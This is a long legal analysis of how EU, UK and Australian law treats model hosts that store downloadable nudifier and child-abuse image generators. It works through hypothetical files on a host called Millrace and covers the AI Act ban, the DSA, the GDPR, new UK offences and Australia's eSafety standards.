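The ban applies to *providers*, who develop an AI system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and to *deployers*, who use one in a professional capacity. It binds providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A man who uses an AI system at home, for his own purposes, to undress a colleague in a photograph is not a deployer, so criminal law applies to him instead. Heinz and Batista Cabanas, describing the political agreement of May 2026, included organisations that host such software among those affected, but the final regulation has no separate duty for hosts.

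A host would be directly liable if it "placed on the market" what its users upload. That term covers only the *first* making available of a system on the Union market, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. When a company uploads a nudifier to Millrace, the company makes it available first, and Millrace continues the supply.

The answer is less clear if the maker of File D is a hobbyist. Under the AI Act, making a system available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. In the Blue Guide, its general guide to product rules, the Commission does not normally regard occasional supplies by hobbyists as commercial. The upload might therefore not count, and a regulator could argue that the first commercial supply is Millrace's own. That argument has some logic, but Millrace did not develop the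 file and does not offer it under its own name, so it still does not fit the definition of a provider. The phrase "putting into service" does not help the regulator much either, because it requires a supply to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. It could be that nobody has broken the ban. That would be odd for a law aimed at tools like File D, and a court might avoid it by finding that a person who publishes such files regularly is acting commercially.

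It is also doubtful that a weights file is an "AI system". Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An adapter is further from being a system than a full model, because it cannot produce anything alone. A Space, which combines a model with a web page and a button, clearly is one. However, the legislators' reference to open-source releases would make little sense if a downloadable model could never count as a system. Shultz and colleagues, writing three months after the regulation became law, still recommended that the rules cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that they did not consider the point settled.

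The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities will handle most cases, and individuals can also go to court. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, Köver reports.

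Even if a host hasn't broken the ban, EU market surveillance rules allow an authority to order it to remove online material about a dangerous product if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. More often, the ban will affect hosts through the DSA. If the uploader's supply is unlawful, the page that offers the file is illegal content "in relation to" that supply, and Millrace must act once it receives a sufficiently clear notice.

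### How product law treats open repositories

Two other EU product laws deal with software repositories more explicitly than the AI Act does. All three laws depend heavily on the idea of commercial activity.

The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires makers of software and connected devices to keep their products secure. Under its recitals, the "sole act of hosting" software on an open repository does not amount to making it available on the market. A repository counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially itself. This is the clearest protection for a host in any of the three laws, but it concerns security flaws, which a nudifier may not have.

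The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whose maker must compensate people for injuries caused by a defect, including medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its recitals apply the same approach to software on open repositories. A victim of File D would face a further difficulty, because a nudifier that makes convincing fakes is working as intended. She would have to argue that the test for a defect covers the safety of the people in the pictures as well as that of users.

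The AI Act gives open-source developers the least protection here. It exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 5, so an open licence is no defence to the nudifier ban. Under one recital, offering AI components through open repositories does not in itself count as monetising them. That helps an uploader show that a free file is not a commercial product, but it does not address whether the repository is acting commercially. Hugging Face and Civitai are businesses that earn money from services built around the files.

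Under Article 6(3) of the DSA, a marketplace where consumers buy from traders cannot use the hosting exemption against consumer-law claims if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace was the supplier. The Product Liability Directive uses the same test to decide when a marketplace can be liable like a distributor. Free downloads from a hobbyist will seldom meet the test, since there may be no trader and no purchase. Millrace would run a real risk of meeting it if it sold access to adapters under its own brand, with the uploader's name in small print.

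### The Commission and Hugging Face

The AI Forensics report on Hugging Face gave the Commission an early opportunity to apply these rules to a model host. On 30 July 2026, two days after the report came out, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and to provisions of the AI Act due to take effect on 2 August (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The nudifier ban was still four months away. Loupia reported that the children's commissioner had alerted Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online material, and Arcom, the regulator that coordinates DSA enforcement in France.

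The Commission does not appear to have opened proceedings against Hugging Face since then. When the ban took effect, it used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to keep illegal apps from users. It could do so because all four are very large services with a duty to assess such risks. Hugging Face has no equivalent duty, so a DSA case would probably fall to a national authority and concern how the company handles notices. That authority would likely be Arcom if the company's main establishment in the EU is in France, where it has offices.

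The Commission's position on the law has changed. While the ban was under debate, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that existing legislation, starting with the DSA, was enough to ensure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. On 2 December she said that removing content after the harm was "not nearly enough". Her second statement better describes the problem with models, since downloaded copies remain after a host removes the model.

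### Personal data and File B

The woman whose face File B reproduces may have a stronger claim under data protection law than under either of these routes. In *X v Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice considered an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

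Prompt removal would normally satisfy the hosting exemption, but the Court held that the operator could not rely on that exemption against a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A *controller* is someone who decides why and how to process personal data, and the Court considered the operator a joint controller with the anonymous advertiser. One reason was that the site's terms let the operator copy, modify and pass on users' advertisements for its own purposes. The operator therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It also had to take security measures against copying. The Court did not regard these duties as general monitoring.

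To use the ruling against Millrace, the woman would need to establish three things. The first is that File B contains personal data. A December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, supports her. The Board regards a model as involving personal data if it was designed to reproduce information about an individual, such as a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it. An adapter trained to draw one woman's face is very similar. Hamburg's data protection authority argued earlier that year that large language models do not store personal data, but its reasoning concerned models trained on text about millions of people.

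She must also show that Millrace is a controller. If Millrace's terms allow it to use uploads for its own purposes, *Russmedia* is a close precedent. If it only stores files on its users' instructions, it has a better argument that the ruling does not apply. A repository also differs from a site that publishes advertisements for profit, and no court appears to have considered the difference.

The duty to check before publication applies only to sensitive data. Information about a person's sex life is sensitive even if it is false, so the duty would cover a page that illustrated File B with sexual images. It usually would not cover an ordinary likeness, since the GDPR does not treat every photograph of a face as biometric data. But a controller needs a lawful basis for processing even an ordinary likeness, and the person depicted could demand erasure without proving that the adapter is a nudifier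 or that anyone has misused it.

Victims of image-based abuse may still need to find the uploader. Morrison Foerster reports that a German bill published in April 2026 would let them obtain court orders requiring hosts to disclose users' details and preserve evidence. The bill is not yet law.

### Files A and D under both routes

Before December 2026, it would have been hard to establish that File D was illegal content unless its page contained illegal pictures. A complainant would have had to show that the uploader was an accomplice to particular offences. She can now cite Article 5, point to a description that advertises undressing, and argue that supplying the file is unlawful because of its intended purpose. Millrace could reply that an adapter is not an AI system, or that its maker is a hobbyist. These are serious arguments, and if they require a detailed examination, the notice may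 not have given Millrace the knowledge that Article 6 requires. But Millrace would be taking a considerable risk by keeping up a file with no evident lawful use. If it removed the file, it would have to give the uploader reasons, and could cite its own terms of service to avoid deciding whether the file was illegal.

A notice against File A is much weaker. The file's stated purpose is holiday pictures, so the complainant has to rely on the second case in paragraph 1a. She can prove fairly easily that the editor undresses people on a plain request. She must then show that it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, which means comparing it with what other makers of open models do and judging what is feasible for a file that anyone can alter. A diligent host could hardly assess that without a detailed examination, so the notice probably would not give Millrace knowledge.

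A market surveillance authority could deal better with File A. It can demand information from the uploader, run its own tests and order corrections. The uploader might retrain the editor to refuse such requests and publish a new version, so ordinary users would still have a working tool. If the uploader is anonymous or lives outside the EU and does not answer, the authority's practical remedy is to ask Millrace to take the page down. Millrace would then have an official finding that File A is unlawful and could no longer plausibly claim not to know.

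## What changed when UK law made supplying the generator a crime?

Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. The offence covers files as well as websites, so a complaint about File D can now allege that the uploader committed a crime by posting it, whatever others later do with it. A host that only stores the file is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A second, stricter offence, for generators of child sexual abuse images, had not taken effect by late August. Neither offence is aimed at general-purpose tools such as File A, and neither seems to be among the crimes that the Online Safety Act requires hosts to work to prevent.

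### When a file counts as illegal content

Millrace lets users share files, so the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to it if it has sufficient links to the UK. The Act defines "content" as anything communicated through an internet service, including "data of any description", so a weights file is content.

*Illegal* content is a much narrower category. Under section 59, content is illegal if it amounts to a "relevant offence", which can happen in three ways:

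- using the words, images, speech or sounds is an offence, as with a threat;
- possessing, viewing or accessing the content is an offence, as with a photograph of child abuse;
- publishing or disseminating it is an offence.

Weights were hard to fit into any of these when no law prohibited possessing or distributing a generator. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* said that models fine-tuned to produce child abuse images were "not currently illegal", although it was a crime to make, possess or distribute the images.

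A complainant had two indirect arguments. The first was that a model that had memorised an indecent photograph of a child might itself be illegal, because English law on such photographs covers data that someone can convert into one. That would require proof of what the weights contain, and most of these models are used to make new pictures. The second was that the uploader had assisted other people's crimes. For fake nudes of adults, this argument was weak for years because making one in private only became an offence under an Act of 2025. The host would also have had to judge the uploader's state of mind, because under section 192 a provider should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental element, and that no defence would succeed. A page with no description gives little basis for either inference.

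The host's duties depend on this classification. Its risk assessment must cover illegal content and the use of the service for *priority offences*, which are crimes listed in the Act's schedules. The host must then take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering priority illegal content and to reduce the risk that its service facilitates those offences. For other illegal content, its main duty is to remove an item swiftly after learning of it.

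Ofcom therefore had few ways to act against nudifiers directly. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudifier website, £50,000 under the Act's pornography rules for failing to check visitors' ages.

### Making or supplying a nudifier

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds this offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", realistic fakes that appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

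A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A generator only has to facilitate creating the images, so an adapter qualifies even though it needs a larger model to work. The law also covers suppliers who are not acting commercially. British law therefore avoids two of the doubts about how the EU's nudifier ban applies to a hobbyist's adapter.

It is enough for the prosecution to prove that a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the uploader supplied the file for making fake nudes. The prosecution does not have to prove that the uploader wanted anyone to make them. A disclaimer would count for little if the file's name and sample pictures contradicted it. A court could also look at the uploader's other files, which would help when a file's name does not show its purpose, as with the model of an actress that Transformer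 found.

The section has no general defence for someone who did not realise what the file was. A person who innocently passed on a renamed copy of File D could argue that their ignorance was one of the circumstances. They could also rely on the courts' usual presumption that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. How far the objective test displaces that presumption is unsettled.

The main defence requires a person to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the generator from being used to make such images without consent. The definition of a generator does not mention consent, so the offence may cover a service that makes fake nudes only of verified customers who ask for pictures of themselves. Such a service would then need this defence.

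Such a service can check identities and refuse requests. Someone who publishes weights can act only before the download, for instance by training the model to refuse or by limiting who receives it. A court might accept those steps as everything reasonable for a downloadable file, or it might decide that the reasonable step was not to publish the file. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory guidance on the offence, which does not bind the courts.

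### Generators of child abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The maximum sentence is five years.

The offence is stricter than the one for nudifiers. It covers keeping a copy of the generator, whereas keeping a nudifier is not an offence, and it has no defence of having taken all reasonable steps. The accused can instead prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the generator was. Someone who received it without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

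In England and Wales, the offence also covers "prohibited images", which include some obscene drawings of children, so an adapter for cartoons could qualify. The Scottish offence in section 74 covers only photographs and images that look like photographs. Some of the 1,105 files that Wang and colleagues placed in their category for minors in sexual contexts may therefore fall under the English offence but not the Scottish one.

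According to the government's factsheet, ministers wanted to ban the models as well as the pictures because offenders adapt ordinary models by training them on abuse imagery or on photographs of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse material, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

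A host cannot easily confirm such a report by testing the file, because a successful test would create an abuse image. The 2026 Act lets ministers authorise people to test models for this purpose. A host without authorisation would be wiser to rely on the file's description, the uploader's history and reports from specialists.

Section 72 was still marked as not in force in the late August 2026 text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The government sets its start date by regulations, so its status may have changed since then. The delay matters because section 99 concerns only images that appear to show adults. Section 99 already covers a nudifier that works on anybody, but a model made solely to produce images of children may fall outside both offences until section 72 starts.

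### What must the host know?

Each offence has an almost identical clause to protect internet service providers. The definition includes anyone who provides a service over the internet, so it covers Millrace as well as companies that supply broadband. Under the clause, Millrace commits no offence by storing a user's file if it meets two conditions:

1. When the user provided the file, Millrace did not know that it was, or contained, a generator.
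2. On knowing this, Millrace promptly removed the file or disabled access to it.

The clause would not protect Millrace for a nudifier that its own staff had uploaded, because the user must not be acting under Millrace's authority or control. It also covers only storage, not running the model for visitors.

The definition of a generator as "a thing for creating" these images suggests that Millrace must know that a file is *for* producing fake nudes. Knowing that it holds the file, or that the file can produce them, would not be enough. If a complainant demonstrates that File A will undress people, Millrace learns what the editor can do, but not necessarily what it is for. A prosecutor could argue that "for" means "suitable for", but most image models would then be generators, and Parliament would have had little reason to ask what a reasonable person thinks the supplier is offering.

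Millrace probably does not need to know that the file is unlawful. Knowing the relevant facts should be enough, because ignorance of the criminal law is generally no excuse. The EU's rule is more lenient because it excuses a host that could not readily have recognised the illegality.

Carelessness does not count as knowledge, but English courts treat a person who deliberately avoids finding out as knowing, so a host could not protect itself by leaving complaints unread. The clause on child abuse generators originally referred to "actual knowledge". The government changed this to "knowing" and called it a minor drafting change, according to the House of Lords transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)*, so the change probably did not lower the threshold.

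The clauses do not prescribe a form for notices or a deadline in hours, and they give the uploader no right to object. Millrace could gain knowledge from a victim's email or from a moderator reading the page. It is less clear whether a junior moderator's knowledge counts as the company's, because criminal law has traditionally looked to a company's most senior people. The law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* notes that the 2026 Act also makes companies liable for any crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. Directors who consent to or connive in an offence are also guilty.

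If a host loses the clause's protection, the prosecution must still prove that the host supplied the file, or offered to, for use as a generator. Parliament evidently thought that storing a file for others to download could amount to this, or hosts would not have needed the clause. A company that leaves a nudifier online after learning what it is would struggle to persuade a court that it was offering the file for some other use.

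### Are these priority offences?

Prosecution is a limited threat to foreign hosts because, for acts committed abroad, both offences cover only UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law. That excludes most of the companies that host models. A prosecutor could argue that offering downloads to people in England is an act done in England, but no court appears to have considered this for a model. Ofcom can act against a foreign service that has sufficient links to the UK, and under section 59 it does not matter whether the conduct behind the content took place in the UK. Ofcom is therefore likely to matter more to foreign hosts than the police, and what it can require depends heavily on whether the offences have priority status.

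Neither section adds its offence to the Online Safety Act's lists, although sections 104, 106 and 107 of the Act that contains them do add new pornography offences. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists the offences that will gain priority status. It includes those pornography offences and the offences of creating or requesting a purported intimate image of an adult, but not the generator offences. Ministers can add offences by regulations but do not appear to have added these two.

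An offence without priority status can still make content illegal if its victim or intended victim is an individual. When someone uploads File D, the victim is hard to identify. Ofcom could point to the women whom users will digitally undress with it. Millrace could reply that the crime is complete as soon as the file is available, before anyone has chosen a victim. But an adapter made to produce nudes of one named woman has an obvious intended victim. Even if Ofcom is right about File D, Millrace only has to remove the file once it becomes aware of it, and has no duty to search for others like it.

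The offence of *creating* a fake may affect hosts more. Once that offence has priority status, a service must reduce the risk that people will use the service to commit or facilitate it. Supplying a tool can facilitate the crime even if the tool is lawful. Ofcom could therefore ask Millrace what it does about image editors in general, without having to decide whether any particular editor is illegal content. The duty requires only proportionate measures, which might include warnings, restricted access or filters on hosted inference.

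The offence of *requesting* a fake would affect sites with bounties like Civitai's. A post that offers payment for a fake nude of a real woman without her consent could be priority illegal content. A request for an adapter that draws her is less clearly covered, because an adapter is a tool rather than a picture.

Existing detection methods offer limited help with models. New Ofcom codes announced in November 2026 require more services to use hash-matching, which compares uploads with a database of known illegal material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026). A similar database of banned weights would miss merged files, and so would the shared fingerprints that Wang and colleagues propose.

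### Why the 48-hour rule does not cover weights

Section 100 of the 2026 Act, also in force since 29 June, gives services up to 48 hours to take down an intimate image after the person shown, or someone acting for them, reports it. The report must identify the image, include contact details and declare that it is made in good faith. The service must also remove any copies it identifies as the same or substantially the same. The duty does not apply if the service considers that the content is not an intimate image, or that the person reporting it is neither the person shown nor their representative. Ofcom can order a service to comply, and disobeying the order without reasonable excuse is a crime.

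The duty covers content that amounts to the existing offence of sharing an intimate photograph or film without consent. In that offence, "photograph" includes stored data that can be converted into one. The woman in File B might argue that this definition covers an adapter trained on her face if it can produce fake nudes of her. That argument is probably wrong, because an ordinary image file always decodes to the same picture, while an adapter needs another model and a prompt, and can produce many different pictures.

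Ministers can adjust the reporting procedure by regulations, but they cannot use those powers to change what counts as an intimate image (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Delegated powers memorandum*, 2026). Extending the 48-hour rule to generators would therefore require a different power or another Act.

The sharing and generator offences also treat hosts differently. Under the law on sharing, an internet service does not count as sharing the images its users post, so its obligations come from Ofcom's regime. The generator offences have no such blanket exemption, and a host that keeps a file after learning what it is risks prosecution. Hosts therefore face a greater criminal risk over generator files than over images, although only images have a fixed deadline for removal.

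The Act's new *image deletion orders*, which were also not in force in late August, have a similar limit. They will let a court order an offender to delete photographs or films, and will be available for the offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image but not for supplying a generator.

### General-purpose models in the House of Lords

In March 2026 the House of Lords debated whether to impose duties on services whose general-purpose AI could produce child abuse images. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed Amendment 209, which would have required every provider of an online service to assess how likely people were to use it to create such images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, or to the National Crime Agency if the Online Safety Act did not cover the provider. It would then have had 14 days to agree on steps to reduce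 the risk. Penalties could have reached £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

Kidron argued that the government had deliberately narrowed her earlier proposal, leaving an offence that did not apply to most providers. She said the offence covered files "deliberately and exclusively created" for child abuse. The enacted wording is somewhat broader, since it requires a thing "made or adapted" for that use and omits "exclusively". She was right that the offence does not cover an ordinary image model, even if users can produce abuse images with one.

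Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the amendment would duplicate the Online Safety Act and could create legal uncertainty. He preferred a government amendment, tabled the same day, that would let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services such as chatbots. Kidron answered that officials had told her this power would not have the same scope as the amendment. Lord Davies, for the Conservatives, asked what standard a provider's own risk assessment would have to meet. Lord Pannick, a crossbench barrister, thought a legal duty to assess the risk would also help parents who sued for damages. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

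Peers also disagreed about how much the existing Act covered. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom had told services that it would treat AI-generated material that users share like any other user content, and that a site on which users make their own chatbots available to others is a regulated service. According to Osborne Clarke, Ofcom considers a chatbot outside the Act if users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, accused Ofcom of "tactical ambiguity" about stand-alone chatbots. Kidron said Ofcom had found it could not enforce the Act against Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexual images, and would act against the social network X for distributing them.

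A model host does not depend on that exception, because its users share files and pictures with one another. The amendment would still have changed its position, because it applied to any online service that people might use to "create or facilitate the creation of" abuse images, which arguably includes a site that offers image models for download. Millrace would have had to assess File A even though nobody made it for abuse. Parliament instead enacted a power concerning services capable of producing AI-generated content, which describes Millrace's hosted inference but not its storage of weights.

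### Files A and D

The case against File D's uploader is straightforward. The file's description advertises undressing, so a reasonable person would consider that the uploader supplied it for that use, and nothing suggests that the uploader took steps to prevent abuse. An uploader in England can face prosecution even if the file was free and nobody has yet downloaded it. Prosecution is much less likely if the uploader is a foreigner abroad. People in England who have downloaded File D commit no offence under section 99 by keeping it, but they may commit one by giving a copy to someone else.

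Millrace is protected while it does not know what File D is. Once a complaint points it to the page's description, Millrace has to remove the file or disable access promptly. It could lose its protection if it waited for proof that the file had harmed a particular woman, because the offence does not require a victim. If any sample pictures are intimate images of a real woman, she can also report them under the 48-hour rule.

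File A is much safer for both of them. Its stated purpose is harmless, and a reasonable person would probably accept it even after seeing that the editor can also produce nudes. That could change if the uploader began posting undressing instructions or replaced the sample pictures with nudes, because the test considers all the circumstances. Section 72 does not cover File A either, since nobody made or adapted it for child abuse images. Someone who later trained it on such images would create a different file, and possessing that file would be a crime once the section is in force.

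If a victim sends Millrace proof that a man used the editor, File A, to make a fake nude image of her, Millrace learns that he committed a crime, but not that File A is a generator, so it can lawfully keep File A online. It may still have to reconsider its risk assessment under the Online Safety Act, and many such reports would make it harder to defend offering File A without restrictions.

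## Which rules have been written for model hosts in particular?

Australia has the most detailed rules written for model hosts. Since 22 December 2024, hosts have had to make uploaders guard against the use of the models they upload for child abuse or terrorist material, and to act once they learn that somebody has used a model that way. These duties apply whether or not the file itself is unlawful. The rules cover little else, and the government plans to replace them with a general duty of care. Campaigners want hosts to test models before they receive a complaint, which the Australian rules do not require.

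A narrower Californian rule, Assembly Bill 853 of 2025, is due to apply from January 2027. It bars sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly supplying a generative system that does not put a hidden mark of origin in its output. The mark helps people recognise a fake but does not prevent one. If separate software adds the mark, anyone with the weights can usually leave that software out. A host facing a penalty would probably argue that Section 230 overrides the rule.

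### Which hosts and which material

In Australia, industry associations draft online safety codes for their members, and the eSafety Commissioner, who heads the online safety regulator, can write a binding standard instead if a draft is not good enough. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant did this in June 2024 for "designated internet services", a residual category that includes most websites and apps. The resulting standard, *Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material* (2024), defines a *model distribution platform* as a service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and which lets users upload them. Hugging Face and Civitai both fit this definition. The standard applies to platforms of any size, and to foreign hosts as far as they serve people in Australia.

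A site whose operators add all the files themselves would fall outside this definition and come under the ordinary rules for websites, which usually begin with a risk assessment. This could affect an archive that copies models from other hosts.

Most of a model host's duties concern child sexual exploitation material and material that promotes terrorism. The child category covers anyone who "is, appears to be or is described as a child", so it includes invented children. It does not include fake nudes of adults. eSafety can order the removal of an intimate image of an adult under other powers, but those powers do not cover the model that made it.

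### Terms of use as a legal duty

Under section 13(3), a host's terms must require the account holder to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that each uploaded model will generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. The terms must also let the host suspend, restrict or remove a model that someone has used to generate such material, and close the account.

Section 13(5) requires the host to enforce its contractual rights appropriately if it becomes aware that an uploader has not taken those steps. Many hosts already forbid abusive models but choose when to enforce the ban. In Australia, a host that ignores a known breach of this term breaks the law. Under section 13(6), the host also bears the *evidential burden* in court, so it must point to evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate before eSafety has to prove otherwise. A moderation log would serve as evidence,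 and hosts must keep records of their compliance for at least two years after the end of the year concerned.

It makes sense to place the first duty on the uploader, who knows how the model was trained, as the host usually does not. It is less clear which steps are appropriate. Under Section 11, hosts are to consider the seriousness of the material, the likely effect of a measure, and whether the measure is proportionate to the risk, given the scale and reach of the service. A company that releases an image model can remove abuse material from the training data and train the model to refuse. A hobbyist with an adapter of a few megabytes has fewer options, and the standard gives no examples of what they should do.

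### Known use as the trigger

Section 15(4) applies when a host becomes aware that an account holder, or a user in Australia, has used one of its models to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. The host must then take "appropriate action", even if nobody has broken its terms. This can include limiting access to the model. A stricter rule applies to forbidden pictures or text stored on the site, which the host must remove as soon as practicable.

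This differs from the EU and British rules, under which a complainant has to show that supplying the file is unlawful or that its supplier offers it for making fakes. Suppose a school in Brisbane tells Millrace that a pupil used File A, the general image editor, to undress a classmate in a photograph. Millrace could probably leave the editor online under the British rules, but the Australian rules require it to respond, though not necessarily by removing the editor. It could ask the uploader for a version that refuses such requests, or make users log in before downloading. A tenth report would justify stronger action than the first, and a single report about File D, the nudifier, would probably justify removal.

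Millrace may also have to act on File D before anybody reports a misuse. If the file works on a photograph of a person of any age and its uploader has done nothing to prevent that, the uploader has broken the term that section 13(3) requires, and Millrace must act once it realises this.

A trigger based on use is weak because the host depends on victims, police and regulators to tell it what people do with downloaded models. Section 27 helps a little by requiring every host to offer an easy way to report forbidden material, which for model platforms includes material that their models generate off the platform. The host must acknowledge the report, investigate it with trained staff and explain the outcome. But a picture rarely identifies the adapter that made it, so the investigation may achieve little.

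Section 22(2) comes closest to a duty to act without a complaint. Hosts must have systems that effectively deter people from using the service for the worst material and disrupt their attempts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), a guide for companies, suggests blocking search terms associated with child exploitation, warning users, and recognising banned users who return. A model host could also block these terms in titles and descriptions, although this would miss the many files that have no description. The duty to use detection technology applies only where that is appropriate.

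eSafety can demand a compliance report from a host once in any 12 months. The host must state how many models it found in breach of its terms on the worst material, how it found them and what it did. Hugging Face and Civitai would have to produce figures that outside researchers have so far had to estimate.

### What the standard leaves out

Model platforms, unlike most services in the residual category, do not have to assess their risks before they start. They must do so only if they later make a material change that could increase the risk. They are also exempt from the duty of file-storage services to detect known child abuse images and known terrorist material. This exemption makes little difference for weights, because the databases of known material contain fingerprints of pictures and not of models. However, it means that a host need not check the sample pictures on a model's page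 against those databases.

A more important omission is the duty to test models. Section 22(3) requires a "high impact" generative AI service, meaning one with a material risk of producing pornographic or illegal content, to prevent its AI features from generating child exploitation material, and to regularly test its models for that risk and adjust them. A note to the definition of a model platform excludes platforms from this category, even if visitors can run a hosted model on the site to make such content. These provisions therefore require a stand-alone nudifier website to test its model, but not a general host that offers the same model through hosted inference. The host must still deter misuse and respond to known misuse.

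A later code, the *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), covers pornography, self-harm material and other content that is lawful for adults but unsuitable for children. Industry associations drafted it, and it has applied since 9 March 2026. It uses the same definition of a model platform and gives these platforms their own list of measures, again without a risk assessment. eSafety's guide lists model platforms both among the services that must assess their risks and among those that need not, but the code itself exempts them. Enforcement is also slower, because eSafety must direct a company to comply with a code before it can seek a penalty, whereas it can go straight to court over a breach of a standard.

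### eSafety and Hugging Face

eSafety's first known intervention with a model host came in 2025. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety action prevents services ‘nudifying’ Australian school children*, a November 2025 press release, Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make child exploitation material, some of it showing real children and survivors of abuse. The regulator compared hosts to app stores and called them "gatekeepers". After it raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms so that all account holders must take steps to minimise the risk that their models will generate child exploitation or pro-terror material.

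Section 13(3) had required this clause for almost a year. eSafety obtained it by negotiation and did not announce a penalty. If the case had gone to court, the maximum penalty for a company would have been A$49.5 million, or 150,000 penalty units of A$330. The law firm Lander & Rogers gave the value of a unit as A$364 in September 2026, which would raise the maximum to A$54.6 million.

eSafety was firmer with a British company that ran three popular nudifier services, which together received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. It issued a formal warning in September 2025 because the company had no safeguards against child exploitation material and even marketed a "schoolgirl" option. The company then withdrew the services from Australia. That was an easier case than Hugging Face, since the company ran the tools itself and its own advertising supplied much of the evidence.

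Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit, carried out about seven months after the announcement, found that few Spaces checked their outputs, which gives some reason to doubt that the new clause changed uploaders' habits. The audit does not show a breach of Australian law, because it did not examine what Hugging Face knew or did about particular models. eSafety does not appear to have taken formal action against any model host since.

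### From known use to foreseeable risk

The standard may not last long. In May, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposed a duty for services throughout the "tech stack", including designated internet services and many generative AI tools. Parliament passed the law in November, and companies that fail to prevent foreseeable harm could be fined billions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law sets minimum safety standards and requires services to address risks from their content, features and tools, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*.

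The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would have started the duty of care 12 months after royal assent and repealed the existing codes and standards on the same day. The House of Representatives amended the bill before it passed, but if the final Act keeps that timetable, Australia's special rules for model platforms will end in late 2027.

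Under the draft, a provider must ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable" and assess the foreseeable risks of its service in writing at least once a year. What is practicable depends partly on what the provider knows *or ought reasonably to know*. A model host could therefore no longer wait for reports of misuse, at least where the misuse is predictable, as with an image editor that undresses people on request. The draft's list of serious harms is also longer than the standard's and includes material intended to cause serious harm by harassing a person, which could cover some fake nudes of adults. However, providers could argue that the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the minister could exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users.

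Some powers are already in force. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites predominantly designed or used to make fake nudes. Under the draft, only app stores and search engines could receive removal notices, and they had 24 hours to comply. A search engine might have to drop its link to a website built around File D, but Millrace would not receive a notice about the file. A general host is not predominantly designed or used to make fake nudes. A Space that only makes fake nudes might count as an app, but an adapter almost certainly would not.

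The independent MP Kate Chaney (2025) separately proposed the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025*, which would have made it an offence to create, train or use tools that help to produce child abuse material. This resembles the British approach.

### Testing models automatically

AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin's organisation, has tested a way for hosts to find harmful applications without waiting for complaints. Its prototype, announced on 5 August 2026, checks whether an application can generate non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces and automatically identified those that could. The organisation concludes that automatic detection is feasible and would substantially reduce the risks it had documented.

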